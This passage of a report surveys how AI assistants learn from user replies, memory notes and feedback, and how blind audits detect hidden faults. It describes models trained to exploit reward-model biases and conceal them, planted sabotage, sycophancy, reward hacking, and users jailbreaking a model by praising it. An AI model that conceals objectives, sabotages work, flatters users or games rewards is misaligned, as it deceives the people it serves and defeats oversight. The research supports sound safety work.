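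Jackson and colleagues expect feedback to become rarer but clearer as Composer takes on longer tasks, because users will judge a finished result instead of a single edit. They are also exploring versions of Composer for particular organisations. Fewer people would supply the reactions for each version, so each mistaken reaction would influence it more.

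## Personal agents trained on what their user says next

A personal agent is an assistant that works with one person's files and programs. Cursor can average many programmers' reactions before it changes Composer, but a personal agent may have only one user to learn from, and few users press rating buttons. Some researchers therefore train these agents on whatever the user says next. Every answer except the last in a conversation gets a reply, so this data is plentiful.

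### How reliable the next message is

*User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* examines two public collections of chats. WildChat contains everyday conversations with OpenAI's GPT models, which people could use for free if they shared their chats. LMSYS comes from a website where people test and compare models, so it has more trick questions and poorly defined tasks.

The researchers read 109 conversations and labelled each message after the first as praise, one of four kinds of complaint, or no feedback. The four kinds of complaint were rephrasing a request, pointing out a mistake and correcting it, pointing out a mistake without correcting it, and asking for missing information. More than half of the later messages contained feedback, and little of it was praise. Two researchers who labelled the same conversations had good agreement on which messages were praise, complaints or neither, with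 a Cohen's kappa of 0.74 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement).

Software did much worse. GPT-4o-mini found only 36% of the messages that contained feedback, and 39% of those it flagged contained none.

Even a correctly labelled message can be misleading. In LMSYS, the requests that led to complaints were of slightly lower quality than average, so some complaints may be due as much to a vague request as to the answer. WildChat showed no such pattern. Refusals explained little, because they made up less than 3% of answers whatever the feedback. Praise can also mislead. Many LMSYS users praised a model to encourage it to break its safety rules. One did so after getting a jailbroken answer by tricking the model into ignoring its safety training. Preference tuning would have made that answer more probable.

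The researchers then used the feedback to train two small models in several ways. The table shows the models' scores on MT-Bench, which has short questions, and WildBench, which has longer and harder ones.

| Training | Vicuna, MT-Bench | Vicuna, WildBench | Mistral, MT-Bench | Mistral, WildBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.09 | 26.0 | 3.09 | −19.0 |
| KTO on LMSYS feedback | 6.09 | 21.3 | 3.88 | −18.8 |
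| KTO on WildChat feedback | 6.15 | 24.3 | 5.08 | 11.7 |
| New answers to WildChat requests, ignoring the complaint | 6.38 | 28.0 | 5.77 | 51.7 |
| New answers to WildChat requests, using the complaint | 6.86 | 23.4 | 6.32 | 31.8 |

Training with KTO on praise and complaints helped Mistral but made Vicuna worse on the harder questions. For the last two rows, GPT-4o-mini wrote new answers to requests that had drawn complaints, and the small models learned to imitate them. Using the complaint to write the new answers helped on short questions and hurt on long ones. The researchers suggest that WildBench requests are already clear, so a model that has learned to guess what users want but haven't said may follow those requests less closely.

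Alternatively, the test may have been at fault, since a language model scored the answers. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) had models revise flawed answers with and without the user's complaint. In 1,000 real examples, a large model fixed the fault 89% of the time with the complaint and 70% without it. A small model fixed it 53% of the time with the complaint and 26% without it.

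They then selected the cases where only the revision that used the complaint fixed the fault, and asked a stronger model which revision was better. The stronger model chose the corrected revision in only 34% of the large model's cases and 54% of the small model's. In the rest, it called a tie or preferred the revision that was still wrong.

A model also judged whether each fault in the real examples had been fixed, but it agreed only weakly with a human annotator (a kappa of 0.24). Don-Yehiya and colleagues therefore ran the same test on 2,000 answers with planted errors. One kind of error removed a crucial detail, such as the condition that limits a database deletion to inactive users. The model's judgments were much more reliable on these answers, with a kappa of 0.81. Feedback raised the large model's success rate from 86.3% to 95.6% and the small model's from 42.7% to 77.9%.

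This is good evidence that users notice faults that models miss, although the experiment tested revision, not training. It also gives a reason to train personal agents separately. A model judged that only 48% of the real complaints would apply to everyone who made the same request. The rest were personal, as when someone asks for a pasta recipe and then says it should be vegan. A personal agent should learn these preferences, but they are noise for a model that everyone shares.

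### From a reply to new weights

OpenClaw is an open-source personal agent that runs on the user's own devices. In March 2026, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *OpenClaw-RL*, described a way to train the model behind it while the user keeps working. The model runs on a separate server, and the loop has five steps:

1. The agent answers the user or runs a command, and the server records what it did. It leaves out background work, such as organising memories.
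2. The next message arrives. It may be the user's reply or the output of a program that the agent ran.
3. A judge model reads the message and votes +1 if the task moved forward, −1 if the user asked for a change or the program reported an error, and 0 if the message is ambiguous. If the judge votes several times, the majority counts.
4. The judge also decides whether the message shows how the agent could have done better. If so, it writes a hint of one to three sentences.
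5. After every 16 usable samples, the server updates the model's weights, and the agent continues with the new version.

The vote makes the whole response more or less probable, whereas the hint works on individual tokens. The system adds the hint to the original request and checks how this changes the probabilities of the four tokens that the model found most likely at each point. The strength of the push on a token v is

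A(v) = w(v) · clip( log p(v with the hint) − log p(v without it), −1, +1 )

where w(v) is the token's share of the probability among those four, and "clip" limits the difference to the range from −1 to 1. Suppose a user dislikes bold text, and that the symbol that starts it has a probability of 60% without the hint and 10% with it. The difference in logarithms is −1.79, which the limit changes to −1. If the four tokens have nearly all the probability between them, the push is about −0.6.

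The limit keeps an odd hint from changing the model too much. The system also generates three hints and uses the one that changes the model's most likely tokens the least. Choosing hints this way made learning faster than choosing at random, but it favours hints close to what the model would do anyway and does not check whether they are true.

Wang and colleagues tested the system with three simulated users who worked on school mathematics. A student wanted answers without bold text, numbered lists or other signs of AI writing, a teaching assistant wanted detailed grading, and a teacher wanted friendly comments. They counted the agent as adapted once its first response met the user's wishes in three sessions in a row. The table gives the average number of sessions this took. Mem0 stores notes about the user without changing the model's weights.

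| | Votes and hints | Votes only | Hints only | Mem0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three users share one model | 10.3 | 14.1 | 29.7 | 14.5 |
| Each user has a separate model | 15.0 | 21.1 | 29.4 | 15.1 |

The main result of about ten sessions comes from a model that learned from three people at once. With one model per user, training the weights was no faster than taking notes, and for the student it was slower (19.2 sessions against 13.4). Running and training the 4-billion-parameter model also took eight graphics processors, and few people have that many at home.

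The simulated users were honest and consistent, and their wishes were easy to check. A comment counted as friendly if it contained phrases such as "well done!", so an agent that praised wrong homework could have passed. The results count sessions and do not measure whether the mathematics stayed correct.

The judge's instructions also cause some errors. The agent gets a +1 when the user moves on, even if the user didn't notice a mistake. A program that finishes without an error message also counts as a success, so the agent could get a +1 for deleting the wrong file. Any request for a change counts against the agent. If someone who eats meat asks for a vegan version of a recipe because a friend is visiting, the agent gets a −1 for a good recipe and perhaps a hint that this user wants vegan food.

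### What voting can repair

Repeated votes help when the judge makes random mistakes. If each vote is right 80% of the time and the mistakes are independent, a majority of three is right with probability

0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.512 + 0.384 = 0.896

or 89.6% of the time. Wang and colleagues used three votes when they trained agents to operate graphical interfaces, and one vote in their other large-scale tests.

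But three votes from one model on the same message are unlikely to be independent. Suppose that 75% of messages are easy and the judge classifies them correctly 95% of the time, but the other 25% are hard and its accuracy on them is only 35%. A single vote is then right 80% of the time. A majority of three is right on 99.3% of the easy messages but only 28.2% of the hard ones, or 81.5% overall, so voting barely improves overall accuracy and lowers it on the hard messages. The polite customer who thanked Kongsilp's shopping assistant and left with nothing may have sent one of these hard messages.

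Adding votes cannot correct a user who is wrong. Suppose the user's own reaction is mistaken 10% of the time. The agent then learns the right lesson in 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 74% of cases with one independent vote, 82% with three votes, and 90% with a perfect judge. But when the user is mistaken, better judging makes the agent more likely to learn the false lesson, which it does 80%, 90% and 100% of the time, respectively. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that misleading corrections could poison the model, and call for stronger filtering of the training data.

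### Learning from a reply without a judge

*Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues, 2026) describes a training method that doesn't need votes or written hints. A model can often correct its answer after reading the user's complaint. The method, self-distillation, uses this ability to train the model to respond from the start as it would have if it had known what the user would say next.

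The software inserts the user's reply into the original request, labelled as a future message, and the same model rescores its original answer. For each token in that answer, the learning signal is

A = log [ p(token, given the request and the reply) / p(token, given the request alone) ]

Training makes a token more probable if A is positive and less probable if it is negative. In one example, a user asks whether water is wet and wants only a yes or a no. The model answers "YES, water is wet", and the user complains that they had asked for one word. Suppose this complaint raises the probability of "YES" from 80% to 88% and lowers that of the comma after it from 50% to 5%. A is then +0.10 for "YES" and −2.30 for the comma, so the model learns to say "YES" and stop.

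Kleine Buening and colleagues trained models on about 14,000 conversations from a part of WildChat that other researchers had selected because it contained feedback. This training raised the win rate of Qwen3-8B, an open 8-billion-parameter model, from 49.3% to 51.9% on a general test of answer quality. Training on the same number of randomly chosen WildChat conversations raised it to 50.7%, about half the gain. The model's score on hard mathematics and coding questions rose from 14.0 to 15.5 with the selected conversations but fell to 13.4 with the random ones.

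Irrelevant replies did little harm in the examples examined. When a user asked for an email to a colleague and then asked what 27 times 4 was, the signal was close to zero throughout, because the second question gave the model no reason to write a different email. Occasionally a change of subject produced a weak positive signal, similar to the +1 that OpenClaw-RL's judge gives when a user moves on.

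Unlike an irrelevant reply, a misleading one can change the model's answer, and the signal depends on the size of that change, not on whether the reply is true. Suppose an agent correctly says that a train leaves at 9:15, and the user wrongly insists on 9:50. If the reply lowers the probability of the correct time from 90% to 30%, the signal is −1.10 and training discourages the right answer. If the model relies on the timetable and the probability falls only to 88%, the signal is −0.02. The method's resistance to false corrections therefore depends on the model's resistance to sycophancy, because a model that is too easily swayed in conversation will also be trained toward the user's errors.

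Kleine Buening and colleagues acknowledge that the method cannot by itself tell harmless signals from hostile ones. They suggest adding principles to the prompt that contains the user's next message, so that the model considers whether to accept what the user says.

### Training with misleading comments

*Agent Learning from Single-Feedback Deployment Experience* (Tan, Li and colleagues, November 2026) directly tested what happens when users' comments are wrong. The agent used a small open model to carry out tasks with files, such as checking whether the code published with a research paper matched the paper's claims. After each task, a simulated user gave a score from 0 to 1 and a written comment.

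The agent trained on seven new attempts at the task, made in copies of the workspace, and not on its original attempt. A frozen copy of the original model graded the new attempts. It wrote a checklist based on the task, the original attempt and the user's feedback, then scored each new attempt against the checklist three times and took the median. Training made attempts with above-average scores more likely and the others less likely.

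The researchers replaced the comments on 20%, 50% or 80% of tasks with confident but false advice, but left the numerical scores correct. The table shows how well the agent then did, out of 100, on tasks it had not trained on. The accurate-feedback figure is from a checkpoint after 300 tasks, while the other trained agents had completed 320.

| Feedback used in training | Score |
|---|---|
| No training | 21.30 |
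| No user feedback, only a checklist based on the task | 28.23 |
| Misleading comments on 80% of tasks, with correct scores | 28.95 |
| Correct scores without comments | 29.10 |
| Accurate scores and comments | 32.56 |

The agent still improved when trained with misleading comments, but an agent that practised without any user feedback improved almost as much. The 0.72-point difference between them may be chance, since two full-length runs with accurate feedback and different task orders ended 0.56 points apart. The misleading comments seem to have removed most of the benefit of user feedback without doing much further damage.

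Tan and colleagues found a similar pattern in a separate test on 100 tasks, where they compared the frozen model's ranking of the seven attempts with the ranking by the true scores. The correlation was 0.816 with accurate feedback, 0.677 without feedback and 0.672 with false feedback.

The checklist gave some protection because the frozen model also read the task and its files. One false comment told the agent to write a report instead of a spreadsheet and to replace a figure of 7.8% with an invented 12.5%. Neither instruction appeared in the checklist. In another case, the task defined rank 1 as the highest average, but the comment said it should be the lowest. One checklist item used the reversed order.

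Comparing each attempt with the average also helps. If a bad comment leads the frozen model to score all seven attempts 0.2 too high, the average rises by the same amount and training does not change. The comparison does not help if the checklist favours only the attempts that follow the false advice.

The experiment was easier than some real situations in at least three ways. The scores were correct, so a bad attempt still received a low score even when the comment beside it was wrong. The false comments had to conflict with the task or its files, so there was always some evidence against them. The simulated user gave false advice about whatever the current task was, whereas a real person tends to be wrong about the same thing repeatedly. If a user misunderstands a tax rule and nothing in the agent's files contradicts them, the checklist provides no basis for rejecting the error.

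### How long the lessons last

In *CLaaS*, Fallah, Naihin and colleagues (2026) measured how much an agent forgets as it keeps learning. Their model had to obey complicated rules while another model tried to persuade it to break them, changing its approach as the first model improved. The model worked through five groups of 20 scenarios. The researchers defined forgetting as the average drop, across the first four groups, from the model's best success rate on a group to its rate on that group at the end.

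With self-distillation, the model lost 4.2 percentage points to forgetting and ended with a success rate of 75.2%, up from 27.2% before training. When the researchers gave the model examples from earlier scenarios instead of changing its weights, it lost 8.9 points to forgetting and ended at 24.1%. The rewards came from a program that checked the rules, so the experiment provides little evidence about the effect of mistaken users. But an agent that retains lessons well will presumably retain false ones too.

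The system can also train on the same recorded conversation several times. With self-distillation, a conversation could stay available for up to 50 weight updates. This reuse helps an agent that has little data, but it would also multiply the effect of a misread reply. With a simpler training method, reusing conversations for up to 25 updates improved the results, while 50 made training unstable.

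### Outliers when there is only one user

Outlier detection normally compares each user with the others, as the trust scores in the BlenderBot research did. An agent with only one user can compare a new reply only with what that person said before, and a difference may just mean that the person has changed their mind.

Kleine Buening and colleagues simulated such a change with a user who preferred one style of answer, for example concise and casual, for 250 interactions and then switched to the opposite. The model quickly reversed what it had learned. An honest user would want this, but it also means that someone else could retrain the agent. In a related test, a simulated user preferred the model's answers after only 50 interactions to the original model's 85% of the time. A relative who borrowed the agent for a few days could easily supply that many interactions.

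Suppose a detector flags any user reply that agrees with fewer than 5% of the last 250. If a user has always asked for short answers and now wants long ones, the detector flags the first 13 requests for more detail. If it only delays training on those replies, the agent adapts from the fourteenth request. If it also deletes them from its records, the share of requests for detail stays at zero, and the agent never learns the new preference. The detector then entrenches the old preference, much as Alexa's faulty rewrite entrenched itself.

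An agent handles slips better if it waits for a second contrary reply, although users must then correct it twice. Suppose that 2% of a user's replies are slips, and that the chance of a real change of mind is 0.5% at each reply. A single contrary reply is then a slip about 80% of the time. After two in a row, the chance that the user has really changed their mind is about 93%. A relative or an intruder would also pass this test, because their replies would be consistent too.

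Comparing users with their own past behavior is even less useful against a long-standing error. If someone always corrects the agent with the same wrong tax rule, their record is consistent, so a detector would accept those corrections. It might even flag the first correction that gets the rule right.

A developer could instead treat facts and preferences differently. A possible starting point is the filter that Don-Yehiya and colleagues used to find complaints that apply to everyone, since a human annotator agreed with 86% of its classifications. The agent could check such complaints against documents, test results or other people's feedback before learning from them, and accept the user's word on matters of taste. But it could still learn harmful preferences. For example, if a user wants to hear that all their plans are good, an agent that learned this preference would become sycophantic.

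## Blind audits of a model trained on a flawed reward

Outlier detection cannot recognise an error that nearly all users reward, so developers also need people to examine what an assistant has learned. Such audits are hard to evaluate, because an auditor who finds nothing may have examined a sound model or missed a fault. OpenAI's testers sensed that something was wrong with the flattering ChatGPT update, but one case doesn't show how often testers miss faults. Blind audits test this by having one group of researchers train a model to have a particular fault and a second group, which doesn't know what the fault is, try to find it.

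The best-known experiment of this kind is described in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), by Marks, Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic. They trained a model to exploit errors in reward models. Meta's assistant had learned to do the same by accident when it said goodbye too often.

### A model with 52 invented biases

Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, describe the three stages of training. Researchers first trained the model, a version of Claude, on documents about an invented Oxford study that had supposedly found 52 odd preferences in reward models, such as favouring recipes that contain chocolate, whatever the dish, and answers that end by recommending a film. They then trained the model to act on most of these biases, and finally to hide what it was doing when people asked.

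The replication used the open model Llama 3.3 70B. The trained model also showed five biases that were described in its training text but that it was never trained to show. This suggests that it had learned a general aim of getting high scores from reward models, not just a list of habits.

### What the four teams found

Four teams then investigated the original model. Three had its weights and a sample of its training data, while the fourth could only send it messages through an API, as an outside customer would. The first three teams found the hidden objective, but the fourth failed despite extensive efforts, according to VentureBeat's *Anthropic researchers forced Claude to become deceptive*. Marks told VentureBeat that audits like these take a team a few days.

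Reading the training data could help a great deal because the documents described the biases outright. The researchers also used sparse autoencoders to find internal features that became active when the model was considering its objective, even during innocent requests.

Direct questions didn't reveal the model's biases, but two indirect techniques sometimes did. In the first, the researchers made the model write the user's next message. Marks explained that the model had learned to conceal its biases only when writing as the assistant. In the second, the model completed a passage that described the assistant from the outside. The first technique revealed information about the biases in 1.2% of samples and the second in 11.4%. For a 95% chance of at least one revealing sample, an auditor would need 249 samples with the first technique or 25 with the second.

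Neither technique worked on the Llama copy once it had learned to hide its aim. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues did find an internal feature that became active when the copy used several of the biases, such as adding a country's population in brackets, but they did not test whether auditors would have understood what the feature meant.

Because only one team was limited to the API, the experiment can't show how much access matters. The flaw it tested also differs from errors learned from users in two ways. Nobody had trained ChatGPT to hide its flattery, which should make such a fault easier to find. But user ratings don't include documents explaining what is wrong with them, so an auditor would have to read many liked answers and notice what they had in common.

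### Automated auditors

People can't play the same auditing game twice, because they know the answer after the first attempt. There are also too few experts for large trials. In July 2025, Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* introduced three AI agents that can repeat an audit as often as needed.

The first agent investigates a model with chat, searches of its training data and interpretability tools. It solved the game of Marks and colleagues in 13% of runs. It tended to stick to its early ideas, so Anthropic ran many copies and had another agent combine their findings, which raised the success rate to 42%. If the runs were independent, four runs would have a 43% chance of at least one success. The copies therefore probably shared some mistakes, or the combining agent often missed the correct answer. Anthropic had also used this game while developing the agent,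 so the results may be too favourable.

The second agent builds tests for behaviours that a researcher has named, such as sycophancy. In 88% of runs, its test could tell a model with the behaviour from one without it. The third agent holds hundreds of conversations with a model to look for anything worrying. It found seven of ten planted behaviours, although a person had to read the many suspicious transcripts it produced. Building a test for a fault is fairly easy once someone has named it, but OpenAI's release checks in April 2025 did not include one for sycophancy.

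### Planted faults that resemble learned ones

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) planted 14 behaviours in a total of 56 models. They taught each behaviour in two ways, with example conversations or with documents describing it, and used two methods to train the models not to confess. An agent based on a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, then investigated each model 16 times. It could make ten guesses per run and succeeded if any was right, which is a generous standard.

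The agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs with chat alone and in 58.0% with the best tool, which used another model to write many varied text openings for the audited model to continue. The hardest models to audit had learned from example conversations and had been trained with KTO not to confess. On these models, the agent's success rate averaged 22.2% across all tools, and no tool improved on chat by more than 2.1 percentage points.

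Several of the planted behaviours resemble faults that assistants have learned from feedback.

| Planted behaviour | Similar learned fault | What the agent found |
|---|---|---|
| Flattering every user | ChatGPT in April 2025 | Found reliably by chatting |
| Steering users towards emotional attachment | The same update's eagerness to prolong conversations | Found reliably by chatting |
| Agreeing with users who are wrong | The model trained on simulated political views | Found in 17 of 64 runs by chatting, and 41 of 64 with Petri |
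| Giving only praise, but just to Anthropic researchers | The model that encouraged harm only among exploitable users | Rarely found by chatting |

Petri is an auditing program that turns short instructions into long conversations. It helped the agent notice deference, probably because a model shows this fault only when a user is wrong and keeps insisting. But Petri made the agent worse at finding some other behaviours, because the agent relied on Petri's summaries and explored less on its own.

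The praise for Anthropic researchers is the most informative case for a fault that affects few users. The agent found this fault in 15 of 16 runs on one model that had it and 14 of 16 on another, after using a tool that had the model write messages as if it were the user. The model invented people who said they worked at Anthropic, and the agent then compared how the model treated researchers from different companies. It is unclear whether this would also work on a model that had learned from ratings to favour a group.

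An unplanned fault in AuditBench came closer to a real feedback error. After finishing their answer, some models went on to write the user's reply. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues discovered this only when they used software to scan 11,060 audit transcripts for problems they had not planted, and a fifth of the transcripts contained it. They had to read the training data to find the cause, a bug that had put a user's message in place of the liked answer in an average of 11.2% of the KTO training pairs. After they corrected the data and retrained the models, the rate in the worst-affected model fell from 66.3% to 0.6%, and the remaining cases were false alarms.

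*Introspection Adapters* (Shenoy, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tests a way to make models describe their own faults. The researchers trained one small add-on across hundreds of models with known planted behaviours, so that each model would report its own behaviour. With the add-on attached to the AuditBench models, the agent succeeded in 59% of runs, compared with 53% with the next-best tool. AuditBench's tests have since been rerun on the corrected models, so the 59% is not directly comparable with the 58.0% above. On the Llama copy with 52 biases, the model reported 16 of them over 100 questions, up from two without the add-on, but it never stated its underlying aim of pleasing reward models.

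### An agent working with a person

In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) tested a short version of the audit that Anthropic carries out before releasing a model. They trained three models to sabotage Anthropic's work, without teaching them to hide it, and added two harmless ones for comparison. An automated auditor held about 2,100 conversations with each model. One researcher then had two hours to classify all five models, and he classified them all correctly.

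The automated auditor's summaries and average scores exposed only one of the three saboteurs. Its scores for individual conversations were nearly always right, but a few bad conversations hardly affect an average. If five of 2,100 conversations score 10 and the others score 2, the average is 2.02. The researcher found most of the evidence by reading the conversations with the highest scores. Averages had also hidden the harm to the exploitable 2% of simulated users.

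### What a random sample can find

Suppose auditors read n random conversations, and a fault appears in a share p of all conversations. The chance that they see it at least once is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If a fault appears in 2% of conversations, auditors need to read 149 for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. For a fault rate of p, they need to read about 3/p conversations for the same chance. If they read 149 and don't find the fault, they can be 95% confident that its rate is below 2%, provided that they would have recognised it.

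A fault that affects 2% of users will usually appear in far fewer than 2% of conversations. If it appears in one in 50 of those users' conversations, it is in only one in 2,500 overall, and auditors need to read about 7,500. If they recognise half of the instances, they need to read about 15,000.

The number of users sampled also matters. If auditors read 75 conversations from each of 100 users, there is a 13% chance that none of them is in the affected 2%. Reading more conversations from the same users would not lower that chance, so it is better to read one conversation from each of 7,500 users.

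### Where to look first

Auditors need to read far fewer conversations if they know where the fault is likely to be. The table continues the example of a fault that occurs in one of every 2,500 conversations. The proportions in the first column are invented.

| Conversations that auditors read | Share with the fault | Number needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.04% | 7,500 |
| From a tenth of users, including 80% of those affected | 0.32% | 935 |
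| With a thumbs-up, given to 30% of faulty conversations and 3% of others | 0.40% | 750 |
| With answers that changed a lot in the latest version (5% of all conversations, including 90% of faulty ones) | 0.72% | 415 |
| With a thumbs-up, from the same tenth of users | 3.1% | 95 |
| With a thumbs-down, given to 0.3% of faulty conversations and 3% of others | 0.004% | 75,000 |

The last row shows the risk of auditing only complaints. Entrenched errors often please the people they affect, as the flattery and the false booking confirmations did, so auditors should read liked conversations too. Complaints are the better place to look for faults that annoy people.

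All of these shortcuts depend on guessing correctly where the fault lies. If auditors read only conversations from people who seem emotionally dependent on the assistant, they won't find out that it gives careless advice to everyone else. So a developer should also keep reading some random conversations.

Software can send the same requests to the old and new models and pick out the answers that differ most. *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* exaggerates the differences between a model and a reference version, which can reveal words that the model would almost never produce in normal use. This could suit assistants that learn from users, because the developer already has the previous version as a reference. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) brings out hidden behaviour with a little extra training on a small, fixed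 set of examples, so auditors do not need to know what triggers the behaviour. Its tests took place in controlled settings and did not compare the method with other kinds of audit.

### Auditing a model that keeps changing

The models in all of these experiments stayed the same during the audit. No published trial appears to measure how well routine audits catch errors in an assistant while it learns from live users, so arithmetic is the best available guide to how often developers should audit.

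If audits take place every T days and each has a chance d of finding a fault, the average delay between the start of the fault and its discovery is

T · (1/d − 1/2)

assuming that the fault stays equally common and can start at any time. Suppose auditors can read about 7,500 random conversations a month. They could read them all at once, with a 95% chance of finding the fault in the example, or read about 1,730 a week, with a 50% chance each time. The average delay is 16.6 days with the monthly audit and 10.5 days with the weekly ones, for the same amount of reading. Frequent, less thorough audits are therefore better in this case, unless the fault takes a long investigation to recognise.

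Neither schedule is fast enough for Cursor, which can release a version of its coding model every five hours. An audit that takes two days would finish about ten versions late. But entrenched errors by definition tend to persist, so auditors can combine samples from successive versions, and a fault they find in an old version is probably still present. Automated tests could check every release for known faults while people look for new ones more slowly.

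Once auditors have found a fault, they need to know when it began so that the developer can decide how far to roll back. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) had an AI agent look for the start of reward hacking in a series of saved versions. In three successful cases, the agent sampled widely, then found one version before the change and one after it, and narrowed the gap between them. In a fourth case, it compared only the first and last versions, which can show that reward hacking exists but not when it began. If the agent halves the gap each time, it needs at most six checks to find the first faulty version among 34, which is about a week's releases on a five-hour cycle. The three successes mostly involved visible habits, such as favourite words or templates, and a subtler fault might be harder to date.

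### Conversations that auditors may not read

People often tell assistants private things, and a developer may have promised not to let staff read their conversations. If auditors can read only the conversations of users who consent, the sample may include too few of the affected users. Suppose the affected users in the example are a quarter as likely as others to consent, perhaps because they talk about addiction or mental illness. Auditors would then have to read about 30,000 random conversations from consenting users, instead of 7,500.

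Invented conversations avoid this problem. The automated auditor that Treutlein and colleagues used found clear examples of sabotage even in models that openly sabotaged fewer than 1% of real coding requests in a separate test. So auditors can sometimes find rare behaviour without reading anyone's private messages, at least when the model doesn't hide it. But they have to think of the right situations. Petri's standard instructions mostly concern dramatic opportunities for sabotage, and would be poorly suited to finding an assistant that encourages lonely people to talk to it all night.

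The auditor's instructions and materials can also affect the result. *Audit tools of the trade* (2026) gave Petri different resources, such as the code of the product it was auditing, compared the scores for harmful compliance, reward hacking and sycophancy, and found that the results can depend on those resources. A developer checking whether sycophancy has increased since the last version should therefore give the auditor the same materials both times.

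### When reviewers disagree

Most recent evidence on reviewers' reliability comes from coding agents, where reviewers judge whether the agent cheated. In *HACKTRACE* (2026), a person who had not seen an AI judge's labels checked 305 attempts, using written guidelines and some help from a language model, and disagreed with the judge on nine. Five of the disagreements were about whether a certain kind of change to a test file counted as a shortcut, and a clearer rule would probably have resolved them.

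Two reviewers can agree and still be wrong. In *BAITBENCH* (2026), two AI judges agreed on 93.6% of attempts. But on 25 deliberately difficult cases that people had labelled, each judge matched the human label in only 19. The judges agreed with each other on 23 of those cases, and in five of the 23 their shared verdict differed from the human label. They would match people more often on ordinary cases, but auditors most need a second opinion on difficult ones.

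False alarms become a problem when faults are rare. In the example with 15,000 conversations, six have the fault and the auditors recognise three. If they wrongly flag 1% of the sound conversations, they will also have about 150 false alarms to investigate. A second reader could remove most of these but might also dismiss a real case, so it is safer to test whether the assistant repeats the behaviour in similar situations.

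Reviewers also need to know what the assistant actually did. *BenchShield* (2026) gave a language model the task, the agent's transcript and the reported result, but no independent record of what happened on the computer. The model missed 65% of the reward hacking cases and wrongly flagged 62.5% of the honest attempts, which is worse than guessing. An auditor who saw only the chat would have the same difficulty with the false restaurant booking.

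## Stored memories and what a user's reset removes

Users cannot audit an assistant's weights, but many assistants let users read and delete saved notes about them. A wrong note should be easier to remove than an error trained into the weights, at least if the assistant hasn't copied the note elsewhere.

### How a note becomes part of an answer

Liang, Kruk and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Personalized Agents from Human Feedback*, built a simple agent that learns only by saving notes. When a user tells the agent something, a language model ignores remarks not worth keeping, such as "thank you", and condenses the rest into a short note, such as "favourite drink is Coke". Software then converts the note into an embedding, a list of numbers chosen so that texts with similar meanings have similar lists. It does the same with each new request, finds the few notes with the most similar numbers,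 and gives the agent a summary of them before it acts.

When new information arrives, the software looks for the most similar existing note. If the two are similar enough, the language model rewrites the old note; otherwise it adds a new one. A user who says "I like Sprite most now" will probably change the note about Coke, but one who says they have given up sugar may end up with two contradictory notes.

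Commercial assistants write many notes without being asked. Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context* explains that Claude saves topics during a conversation. In ChatGPT, a background process called "dreaming" picks out useful information from a user's chats, according to Windows Report's *OpenAI Upgrades ChatGPT Memory With Smarter Recall and Better Personalization*. OpenAI reported that the long-term accuracy of ChatGPT's memory rose from 52.2% in 2025 to 75.1% in 2026, so many of its notes may still be wrong.

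A wrong note can also lead to more notes that seem to support it. Suppose a user mentions that their sister is allergic to penicillin, and the assistant records that the user is. A month later, the user asks for a packing list, and the assistant includes a medical alert card. The user skims the list and says thanks. The assistant then writes a summary of the trip that mentions the card, and the next time it looks for medical information, it finds two notes that seem to confirm each other. This feedback loop entrenches the error without changing the model's weights.

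### Correcting a preference that has changed

Liang and colleagues tested how well their agent could replace outdated notes. In one set of tasks it fetched and put away household objects for 40 simulated users, and in the other it chose products for 20 simulated shoppers. The agent could ask a question before acting, receive a correction after a mistake, or both. Once it had learned the users' preferences, the researchers changed those preferences and let it learn again. After each round of learning, the agent did new tasks with only its notes to rely on, and the table gives the percentage it got right.

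| | Household, original preferences | Household, changed preferences | Shopping, original preferences | Shopping, changed preferences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | 32.3 | 44.8 | 27.8 | 27.0 |
| Questions only | 54.1 | 35.7 | 34.4 | 56.0 |
| Corrections only | 67.9 | 68.3 | 38.9 | 66.9 |
| Questions and corrections | 70.5 | 68.8 | 41.3 | 70.3 |

In the household tasks, the agent that could only ask questions did worse after the change than an agent with no memory at all. It already had notes on each user's preferences, so it did not ask about them, and nobody told it that the notes were out of date. Outdated notes are not always worse than none, since the same agent still did much better than the one without memory in the shopping tasks.

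Liang and colleagues also proved, for a simplified version of the problem, that an agent that never learns from corrections can keep making mistakes on a constant share of its tasks after preferences change. An agent that updates its memory after the first mistake makes at most about one mistake per change. The proof assumes that one correction fully repairs the memory, but the real system rewrites only the closest note and can leave the old preference in another.

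The simulated users were also unusually helpful because they pointed out the agent's mistakes and said what they wanted instead. Potts and Sudhof found that real users often say nothing when an assistant fails. An agent that waits for corrections would therefore keep using many outdated notes.

### Rules that later evidence may not change

Notes can also help an agent get better at a job. Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem (2026), in *Learning on the Job*, tested this with Spark, a memory system made by their employer, The Memory Company. The agent handled 97 simulated banking requests, four times each, and could search about 700 policy documents. After each attempt, it wrote a rule about what to do or avoid in a given situation.

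Without memory, an agent based on the open model Mistral Large succeeded in 6.4% of attempts. The rate rose to 10.3% when the agent learned only whether it had succeeded, and to 17.0% when it also saw the correct actions after a failure. With the stronger Claude Sonnet 5, such corrections raised the rate from 24.8% to 39.7%. The Mistral agent still did not apply its lessons reliably. After corrections helped it succeed at a task, it succeeded again on the next attempt only 65% of the time.

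All the feedback was correct. Tablan and colleagues acknowledge that real feedback can be late, missing or wrong, but they treat noise as outside the paper's scope and leave it to other parts of Spark, including its trust-weighted retrieval and automatic curation. They show that an agent can learn from good feedback, but not how much damage bad feedback would do.

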